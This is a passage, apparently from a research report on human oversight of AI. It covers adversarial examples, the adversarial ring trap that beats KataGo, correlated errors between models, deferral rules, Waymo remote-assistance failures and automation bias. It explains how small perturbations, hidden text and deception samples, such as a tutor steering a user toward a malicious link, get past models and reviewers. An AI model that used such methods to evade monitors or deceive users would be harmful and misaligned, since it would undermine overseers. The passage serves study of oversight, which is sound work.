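In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online workers and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, the same written questions on factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and detecting deception. The workers' majority answer was right on 49.9% of the test questions and the model's on 68.9%. In the main comparison, the workers did better on only one of the eight question sets, a deception task with 60 test questions, where they got one more right than the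 model.

Unaided workers were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, or about 29% of the questions the model got wrong. That is well below the workers' overall accuracy of 50%, so those questions were also harder than average for people. Specialists would presumably do better, since some of the questions were at graduate level in science. On the other hand, the model was small even for its generation.

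### Why an invisible change can flip a classifier

Attackers choose inputs to cause mistakes, which nobody did in the cases so far. A very small alteration can be enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation for this, which is mostly arithmetic.

A simple image classifier could multiply each number in an image by a weight and add up the results, with a high total meaning "cat" and a low one meaning "dog". A small colour image, 224 pixels square, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An attacker changes each number by one step, raising it if its weight is positive and lowering it if its weight is negative. Each change raises the total by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but all 150,528 changes together raise it by about 5.9, which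 may easily be enough to change the classifier's answer from "dog" to "cat".

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because about half of the changes would push the total up and half would push it down. The typical net shift would be 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the deliberate changes. This is why a network can handle grainy photographs and still fail on a carefully altered one with no visible flaws.

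Over very small changes, many real networks behave roughly like a weighted sum, so an attacker with access to the network can calculate whether to raise or lower each number in the input. In the paper's best-known example, a network that was 58% confident that a photograph showed a panda became 99% confident that it showed a gibbon. An oversight system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would not have sent this one.

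In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer an account of what the network is responding to. They altered images so that a network would assign them to a different class, relabelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label in this training set looked wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified about 63% of ordinary images, where guessing would have given 10%. The alterations evidently contained patterns that do help to tell the classes apart, though people don't notice them. A person who relies on other features will not be misled when an attacker manipulates these patterns.

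Engineers can train a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them, but this may make it worse at handling other inputs. In the 2021 comparison, networks with stronger adversarial training performed worse on ordinary distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 50%.

### Whether the same images affect people

Adversarial images can also mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more errors on the altered images than on the originals or on images with the same alteration added upside down, which degrades the image about as much but no longer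 points toward a particular class. When the picture belonged to neither category, the alteration biased their choice toward the one the experimenters had targeted. The effect was modest, and the alterations were large enough to be visible on a screen.

In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess the label. The first of their eight experiments used strange patterns that neural networks had classified with high confidence as real objects. Given a choice between the machine's label and a random alternative, people picked the machine's label about three-quarters of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

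This shows that people can sometimes work out what misled a machine, but not that the picture misled them too, because nobody had to believe that the pattern was a real object. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) also dispute how general the result is. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* they reanalysed the data, ran five new experiments, and found much weaker agreement, which depended heavily on the choice of images and the alternative labels offered.

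In the most careful test, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants had unlimited time to compare two versions of one photograph, each altered to push a neural network toward a different class. They were asked, for example, which picture was more like a cat, even if the photograph contained no cat. They chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance predicts, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. At that level the preference was reliable but small, a few percentage points above 50%.

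These effects are much weaker than those on a network, which can call a vase a cat, while people forced to choose between two pictures of a vase show only a slight preference. Alterations made to fool ordinary networks pose little threat to a reviewer who has to say what is in the picture.

Attackers may have more success if they target the human reviewer. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained to resist attacks to guide changes to images. These fairly small changes strongly disrupted what people reported seeing, while changes of the same size based on ordinary networks did not. The human advantage therefore depends partly on attackers not yet having tried very hard to overcome it.

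### The Go programs that lose to a simple trick

The clearest case of people seeing what a stronger machine misses comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any person. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

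The attacker is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by drawing it into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the stones. A competent human player can see the threat many moves earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

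KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first trained KataGo on examples of the trap. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them. The third replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

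A spectator who knew the trap could have warned KataGo in time. But if the same spectator had overruled KataGo whenever they disagreed with its move, they would have ruined almost every ordinary game, because in ordinary positions KataGo is nearly always the one that is right. In the report's terms, the correction opportunity is real but tiny, and the override risk is enormous. The spectator helps only by intervening in this one type of position.

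A program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo exposed this one after players had used KataGo for years without noticing it. Once players knew the pattern, they could recognize and even exploit it. A reviewer who has studied known failures may be much more useful than one who relies on general good judgment, but only against kinds of failure that have already been discovered.

### Judging the content and looking for tampering

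A reviewer can easily say what an adversarial example shows, but will find it nearly impossible to tell that anybody has tampered with it. Someone who sees the altered panda will correctly say "panda" without suspecting an attack. If their job is to screen images for tampering, they will find nothing wrong with the picture and let it through to the machine.

This affects where in a process the person should be. A reviewer who classifies the image independently can overturn the machine's mistake, but one who inspects inputs before the machine reads them will miss it, however attentive they are. So will anyone who sees only the machine's conclusion, such as "Gibbon, 99%", without the photograph to check it against.

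Software also reads content that people do not see, such as white text on a white page or instructions in a file's hidden data, so a person may judge a document correctly without knowing why the software got it wrong.

Independent judgment helps only if the person can do the task themselves. Almost anyone can recognize a panda, but few people could correctly judge a record of network traffic, or a scan with a faint early tumour, without help. In those cases an attacker needs to fool only the machine, because the person has no reliable answer of their own to check the machine's against.

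### Using a second model instead

A second model is cheaper than a person, works faster and doesn't get tired. It can also read every case, including those the first model passed as harmless. But models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

This was already visible in the 2020 images. On the cue-conflict pictures, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network whose designers modelled it on the brain's visual system. That was more than twice the figure between two people. The highest value in the study, 0.793 on line drawings, was between two networks with quite different structures, one 18 layers deep and the other 121.

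Training data seems to matter more than design. The 2021 study compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a network of another design trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of various artists. On line drawings, ResNet-50's error consistency was 0.68 with VGG-16 and 0.10 with the second ResNet-50. On silhouettes, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, so training data does not always matter more. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, which would also help explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

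Two language-model studies from 2025 found something similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

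Oversight is especially difficult when two models give the same wrong answer, because the second answer looks like confirmation of the first. Different wrong answers would at least show an overseer that one of the models had failed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to account for which wrong answer a model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option. They too found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, even after accounting for how good those models are. A second model used to check the first may therefore share its errors and score them too leniently.

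A model's errors are less correlated with people's errors than with another model's. Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models. Whether a person is the better backup also depends on the person's accuracy. In the earlier example, a person who errs on 10% of cases could correct 36% of the errors of a machine that errs on 5%. A second model that also errs on 5%, with a correlation of 0.60, could correct 38%. Its override risk would also be lower, at 1.9% of all cases compared with 6.8% for the person.

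In that example, the lower correlation does not quite make up for the person's extra errors. So on an ordinary workload, a second model can be as good a backup as a person, or better, if people are much less accurate at the task. The case for using a person as the backup is strongest when an attack that fools one model is likely to fool the other, but a person can still recognize the input.

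## Sending the unusual case to a person

Deferral means sending people the inputs they handle better than the machine and letting the machine handle the rest. It spares the reviewer from searching for a few errors among thousands of correct answers. But the software has to choose which inputs to send before anyone has checked which of its answers are wrong.

### Handing over when the machine is unsure

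C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). It applies to any system that can decline to answer, such as a machine that reads postcodes and leaves the illegible ones to a clerk.

1. For an input x, the system estimates the probability P(y|x) of each possible answer y.
2. It picks the most probable answer. That answer's probability is the system's confidence, so its chance of being wrong is 1 − max P(y|x).
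3. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs d. The system answers if its chance of being wrong is at most d, and otherwise declines.

If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while declining the same number of cases. If the clerk misreads 10% of the declined envelopes and we ignore the cost of the clerk's time, d is 0.10, and the machine should keep every envelope whose most likely reading has a probability of at least 90%.

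A classifier's probabilities are least likely to be correct on unusual inputs. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" must divide 100% between them even when the picture shows a tractor. Confidence can also rise as an input moves away from anything in the training data. Many classifiers compute a weighted sum s and convert it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If s is 2, the confidence is 88%. An input whose features are all ten times as large has an s of 20 and a confidence above 99.99999%, so Chow's rule would leave it to the machine, although the training data may have contained nothing like it.

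### Looking for unusual inputs directly

Engineers can instead add a detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data, whatever the classifier's confidence. One common version works like this:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record, for each, the list of numbers f(x) that one of its last layers produces.
2. For each class c, compute the average list μ_c. Also compute the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the examples usually vary around their class averages.
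3. For a new input, compute its distance to the nearest class: D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c). The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training examples vary little.
4. Send the input to a person if D(x) exceeds a threshold.

Engineers can set the detector's threshold using only ordinary inputs, for instance so that it flags 5% of them. They can't use this method to estimate what share of unusual inputs it will flag, because nobody has a representative sample of the unusual inputs it will encounter.

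The detector also depends on what the network represents. The patient who refuses blood may have a file that looks typical, and the detector would then give it a small distance. Modelling the training images themselves does not always help either. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) tested models that estimate how probable an image is. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

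Two Waymo recalls show that this stage can fail because the software misses the unusual case, or because it detects the case but doesn't respond safely. Waymo's cars could drive at speed into closed-off freeway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. One reason was that the software sometimes failed to recognize the zone, and a zone it doesn't recognize won't trigger a request for help. In the other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software did detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but on faster roads the car might slow down without stopping.

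### What an imperfect detector is worth

Suppose that 2% of inputs are unusual. The machine errs on 3% of ordinary inputs and 60% of unusual ones, and the person errs on 10% and 15%, respectively. Deferral is meant for this situation, where the person is far better than the machine on unusual inputs but far worse on ordinary ones. The detector in the last row finds half of the unusual inputs and also flags 5% of the ordinary ones.

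| Arrangement | Cases sent to the person, out of 10,000 | Errors, out of 10,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 414 | 4.14% |
| Person alone | 10,000 | 1,010 | 10.10% |
| Perfect routing of unusual inputs | 200 | 324 | 3.24% |
| Imperfect detector | 590 | about 403 | about 4.03% |

Perfect routing prevents 90 errors, but the imperfect detector prevents only about 11. The detector sends the person 100 unusual inputs, which prevents 100 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 45 errors. It also sends 490 ordinary inputs, on which the person makes more errors than the machine, adding 490 × (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ 34 errors. The organization therefore needs about 55 reviews for each error it avoids. If the detector flagged more than about 6.6% of ordinary inputs, it would add more errors than it prevented.

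Even perfect routing leaves 294 errors on ordinary inputs, which only error redundancy could reduce.

The example so far assumes that the machine errs equally often on the unusual inputs the detector finds and those it misses, which is probably too optimistic. A detector tends to find inputs that look strange, and may miss those that look normal but cause the machine to err. Suppose the machine errs on 40% of the unusual inputs the detector finds and 80% of those it misses, which still averages 60%. The person now prevents only 25 errors on unusual inputs and adds the same 34 on ordinary ones, so the error rate rises to about 4.23% and the organization would do better to switch the detector off.

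### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the cost of declining as fixed, as if the person were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly*. They train the machine and the deferral rule together, using records of what people decided in past cases. Let s(x) be 1 if the system defers case x and 0 if it decides the case itself. In its simplest form, training minimizes the average of

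(1 − s(x)) × (machine's loss) + s(x) × (person's loss) + γ s(x)

where γ is a price for the person's time. If the person's average loss is the same for every kind of case, the result is Chow's rule again. If it varies, the system can learn to keep a case it finds difficult because the person finds it harder still.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best possible rule when every error costs the same and the person's time is free. Let e(x) be the chance that the person is right on a case like x. The system should defer if and only if

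e(x) ≥ max P(y|x)

On a case x, the machine's chance of error is 1 − max P(y|x) and the person's is 1 − e(x). The total error rate is an average over all cases, so it is lowest when each case goes to whichever of the two is less likely to be wrong. If using the person's time adds a penalty γ, a case goes to the person only when e(x) exceeds the machine's confidence, max P(y|x), by at least γ.

This rule can contradict Chow's. Suppose the machine is 70% confident on one case, where the person has a 60% chance of being right, and 92% confident on a second, where the person has a 99% chance. With a threshold of 90%, Chow's rule defers the first case and keeps the second, for an expected 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48 errors. The better rule does the reverse, for 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 errors. Leaving both cases to the machine would give 0.38, so in this example deferring by confidence is worse than not deferring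 at all.

In practice, nobody knows e(x) or the true probabilities, and a network can't easily learn by counting errors, because a small change in its settings usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to add "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training case, with true answer y, the network pays a penalty of

−log p(y) − [person was right] × log p(defer)

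where the bracket is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes up the probability of the true answer. The second also pushes up the probability of "defer", but only on cases that the person got right. For cases like x, the average penalty is smallest when p(y) = P(y|x)/(1 + e(x)) and p(defer) = e(x)/(1 + e(x)). "Defer" then has the highest probability exactly when e(x) exceeds the machine's confidence, so a flexible enough network with enough data will arrive at the best rule.

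The problem with unusual inputs is a lack of data. Learning to defer works by finding the kinds of case on which people have done better in the past, so it suits difficulties that recur, such as blurred scans. A truly new situation is missing from the records, so the network's estimates of its own accuracy and the person's are only guesses there. The estimate e(x) also describes the people who decided the past cases, and may not apply to whoever is on shift now.

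### A test on many kinds of question

Xu and colleagues, whose comparison of online workers with GPT-5-mini appeared in the previous section, also tested whether deferral could make use of their differences. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources but left one source out of the deferral tests because the model answered 98% of its questions correctly. Of the remaining 1,586 questions, they used 40% to set the deferral rules and the other 952 to test them. The model produced 20 answers to each question, each with a stated confidence level. At least three of the 420 workers answered each question and rated their confidence. The researchers then adjusted the stated confidence levels to match how often answers at each level had been right.

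One rule, Chow's, replaced the model's answer with the workers' majority answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. A second rule also required the workers to be confident. A third deferred to the workers only if the model's confidence was below the threshold and no higher than theirs.

The second and third rules did best, with 69.3% of the test questions right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. That 0.4-percentage-point gain was four questions, three on facts that could be looked up online and one from graduate-level science. The correction opportunity was 8.9%, so the rules achieved about a twentieth of the gain possible with a perfect selector.

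Even the small gain is uncertain. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 points. They had planned for a larger effect, based on an earlier study by Jain and colleagues (2025), in which the AI answered 87.7% of factual questions correctly, people 80.6% and the combination 89.3%. People were much closer to the AI in accuracy in that study, which may explain why combining them helped more.

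The rules rarely deferred, keeping the model's answer on roughly 93% to 99% of questions. Deferring more often would not obviously have helped. On 122 test questions selected for the model's lowest confidence, the model was right on 37.7% and the unaided workers' majority on 35.2%. These questions were hard for both, but deferral helps when questions are hard for the model and easier for people. The best threshold rule raised accuracy on these questions to 41.8%, and perfect selection between the model's and workers' answers would have raised it to 53.3%.

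Confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the questions about deception, in which workers and model had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AUROC, a standard measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the 191 questions the researchers picked for low confidence, the best method reached 0.81, though some of this may only reflect differences in difficulty between the question sets. On the 306 deception questions, every method they tried scored about 0.5. Adjusting the confidence figures afterwards can't fix this, because right and wrong answers have the same figures to begin with.

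The researchers also tried deferring parts of a question to a person. The model split each question into smaller tasks, answered them, and passed on those where its confidence was below 0.8. This seemed to help with questions that needed several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 deception questions in the test. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model turned the conversation into ten tasks, all about gardening. None of them was about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously, so even a person who answered them all perfectly could not have caught the deception.

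Deferring to a person based on the type of case may be more promising than deferring based on confidence. In one of the deception sets, the workers caught attempts at social manipulation, such as steering a user toward giving up a researcher's email address, that the model missed, while the model caught technical threats, such as disguised links, that they missed. An organization could send possible social manipulation to people and technical threats to the model. But the researchers noticed this pattern after looking at the answers, and it rests on few cases, so it would need testing on new ones.

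### Why deferral did better in medicine

A medical study got much better results. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*, describe a system called CoDoC that decides whether to accept an AI's diagnosis or leave the case to clinicians. CoDoC learns from past cases, using only the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It never uses the scan itself. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better. For example, if the AI had been right on 70% of past cases with middling scores and the clinicians on 85%, CoDoC would leave such cases to the clinicians.

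On historical UK breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each scan and disagreements go to arbitration. It missed no more cancers and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tests on tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems, without missing more cases.

The most important difference from the study by Xu and colleagues is probably how well the people performed relative to the AI. Clinicians outperformed the AI in some range of its scores, so deferring those cases to them could improve results. The online workers trailed GPT-5-mini by 19 points overall and were no better than it even where its confidence was lowest. CoDoC also handled one narrow task at a time and had many past cases of the same kind to learn from, whereas the 1,886 questions ranged from reading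 comprehension to sabotage.

The two results also measure different things. Much of CoDoC's benefit is that clinicians have fewer scans to read, while Xu and colleagues counted only correct answers. The clinicians in the historical data read the scans as part of their normal work, and clinicians who receive only the cases a machine could not settle may perform differently. The CoDoC study is good evidence for deferring familiar kinds of difficult case, but it hardly tests what happens when the scans change.

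### Weights that stop fitting

An organization can combine the machine's answer with the person's instead of choosing one, weighting each by its past accuracy. When the cases change, these weights can go wrong in much the same way as a deferral threshold, and the model in Byun and Wilder's paper can be used to work out how.

Suppose a person forecasts some quantity, such as the result of an experiment, and the forecast h is the best possible given what the person knows. Let r be the part of the AI's forecast that could not be predicted from h. The combined forecast is h + b·r, where b is the weight on the AI's new information. Compared with using h alone, the average squared error falls by

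2bc − b²v

where c is the covariance of r with the true value and v is the variance of r. The best weight is b = c/v.

Suppose v is 1, c is 0.3 and the person's average squared error is 0.50. The best weight, 0.3, lowers the error to 0.41. The organization then moves to a new kind of task on which c is only 0.1. The AI's output still contains information that the person lacks, but if the weight stays at 0.3, the error rises to 0.53, which is worse than ignoring the AI. The formula implies that a weight tuned on old tasks becomes harmful once c drops below half its former value.

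A cautious organization can choose the weight for the worst case it considers plausible. With a weight of 0.1, the error would be 0.45 on the old tasks and 0.49 on the new ones, so the organization gives up almost half of the original gain to ensure some gain on both. Byun and Wilder's guaranteed rules are based on the same kind of caution. If c might be zero or negative, no positive weight is safe.

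The organization may not notice that c has changed. Byun and Wilder point out that a scientist can easily collect an AI's forecasts for many experiments and compare them with her own to see how often she and the AI disagree, but she has to run the experiments to learn which forecasts were right.

### Robotaxis that request help

Driverless taxis on public roads defer unusual situations to a person through remote assistance. The person gives the car information or advice from elsewhere while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo classifies its system as one that must also be able to come to a safe stop without anyone's help.

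In the Austin school-bus incident of 12 January 2026, described at the beginning, a remote worker wrongly answered "No" to the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. in clear daylight, on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. The Waymo car, coming toward the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the lane next to the Waymo. The worker answered after those cars had passed. The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

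The software had correctly stopped, but the worker's answer undid this. Better detection of unusual inputs would not have helped, because the case did reach a person. It is not clear why the worker got it wrong. The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Five human drivers also passed the bus, although they may have seen the signals and ignored them.

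The car's software might have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a final decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software puts the chance of an active school bus at 90%, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is active is

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

That is far too high to drive on. A second "No" from another worker would reduce it to about 2.4% if the two workers' errors were independent, but they might well not be if both were looking at the same unclear video. Because a wrong "No" could kill a child and a wrong "Yes" would cause only a short delay, it would make sense to require more evidence for moving than for staying put.

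Waymo's software had also passed school buses without any known mistake by a remote worker. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of it near students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) identifies the defect as driving on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo said it had repaired them by 17 November, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The Austin incident with the remote worker came eight weeks later.

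In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The regulator may be counting incidents that came to light later, since most of the violations Austin had reported by January happened before the repair. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March 2026.

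The NTSB's account is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported when the investigation opened in January 2026 that it could take 12 to 14 months, so a final report may not come out until early 2027.

One wrong answer is little evidence of how reliable remote assistance is overall. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better around them than human drivers. Even if this is true, it reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote workers. To judge the remote workers' contribution, we would need to know how many requests the cars send, how many answers are wrong, and what the cars would have done without them. Wrong answers are also easier to notice than answers that prevent a violation, because a school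 bus's camera may record the result.

### When every car needs help at once

Deferral also requires somebody to be free to take the case. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the requests.

An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 24 requests arrive each minute. If the cars run into difficulties independently, the number will usually stay within about five of that average and will very rarely exceed 40. Then a power cut raises requests to 60 a minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait 15 minutes for an answer. When the power returns and requests fall back to 24 a minute, the workers still need nearly 40 minutes to clear the queue.

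The spare capacity looked ample only because the requests were independent, and they stop being independent in a common-cause failure such as a power cut.

Human review also prevents the most errors per case during such a surge. In the earlier routing example, with the imperfect detector and 2% of inputs unusual, each review prevented 0.018 errors on average. If the share of unusual inputs jumps to 20%, the detector sends more than twice as many cases to a person, 1,400 out of 10,000, and each review prevents about 0.30 errors. An organization that staffs for a normal day will therefore run short of reviewers when each review prevents about 17 times as many errors.

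One response is to raise γ in the deferral rule as the queue grows, so that only the cases that would gain most from human review reach a person. The machine then decides the rest itself, in conditions where it is unusually likely to be wrong. Another response is to send one answer to many cars, such as telling them all that the traffic signals in a district are out. This would make the queue much shorter, but a single wrong answer would misdirect the whole fleet.

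Cars that are waiting also need something safe to do. Stopping is usually the safest choice for a single car at a junction, but when hundreds of cars stop at once, they can block the streets for other traffic, including fire engines and ambulances.

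## Whether reviewers notice the machine's errors

Reviewers usually see the machine's answer along with the case, or a screen on which the machine has flagged nothing. The correction opportunity calculated so far is based on people who judged without seeing the machine's answers. A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer may just repeat it, even when it is wrong.

In the earlier example, the machine errs on 5% of cases and the person on 10%, and the person working alone is right on 36% of the machine's errors. Suppose the person sees the machine's answers and accepts them without checking on a random half of all cases. The correction opportunity halves, from 1.8% of cases to 0.9%, and so does the override risk, from 6.8% to 3.4%. The person's error rate falls from 10% to 5% − 0.9% + 3.4% = 7.5%, so their measured accuracy improves. But the person now corrects only 18% of the machine's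 errors, and the error correlation rises from 0.41 to about 0.65.

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction even though other available evidence contradicts it.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what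 to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

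The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid was right on 88, so students supervising it did hardly better than if they had always obeyed it. Students working alone almost never missed the events that the aid failed to announce, so most of those failures were easy to correct for anyone watching the gauges.

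On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

A later experiment in Skitka's report suggests that people who follow wrong instructions often haven't looked at the contrary evidence. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. This time the experimenters told them both readings and how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students showed no general preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. They made this choice on paper, without having to operate a joystick at the same time, but the result suggests that people can weigh conflicting readings sensibly once they notice the conflict.

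In the simulator, 48 pairs made about as many errors of each kind as 48 students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have been distracting, but second reviewers in real workplaces often have other work too.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Professionals can make omission errors too, even in a task they do every day. In breast screening, a reader (often a radiologist) examines mammograms and decides which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that may be suspicious. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) analysed the reader and the software as a redundant pair, like two separately written programs.

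An earlier British trial with 50 mammogram readers found that computer-aided detection software had no significant effect on their average accuracy. The software had missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show how readers respond to such failures. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged them without the marks.

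| What the software did | Cancers recalled by readers with the software | Cancers recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The cancers that the software missed were also harder to detect for readers who never saw its marks, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty would predict. Seeing the software's output seems to have made readers even less likely to detect them.

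Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with the software recalled fewer cancers even when it had marked them correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap between the groups was nine percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, so general reluctance probably explains only part of the gap for unmarked cancers. Six of the cancers may have been impossible to see on the films. Excluding those six, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

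People often blame such errors on complacency. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, think this is too simple and describe three other ways in which software can lead a reader to miss something:

- The reader may stop searching too soon, sometimes because checking false alarms has used up the available time.
- The reader may notice a suspicious feature and then dismiss it because the software did not mark it.
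- The reader may come to require stronger evidence before acting without a prompt from the software.

It can even be reasonable to take the absence of a mark as evidence. Suppose a reader sees a faint feature and puts the chance of cancer at 20%. The software leaves 10% of cancers and 40% of healthy cases unmarked. If it marks nothing, the chance of cancer falls to

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 6%

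A reader who recalls women at a 10% risk would no longer recall this woman. The calculation is correct on average, but the software may do much worse on faint cancers. If it leaves 40% of those unmarked, the chance of cancer is still 20% when there is no mark. So even a careful reader who relies on the software's overall record will tend to dismiss the cancers it is worst at detecting.

### Skilled readers and experienced readers

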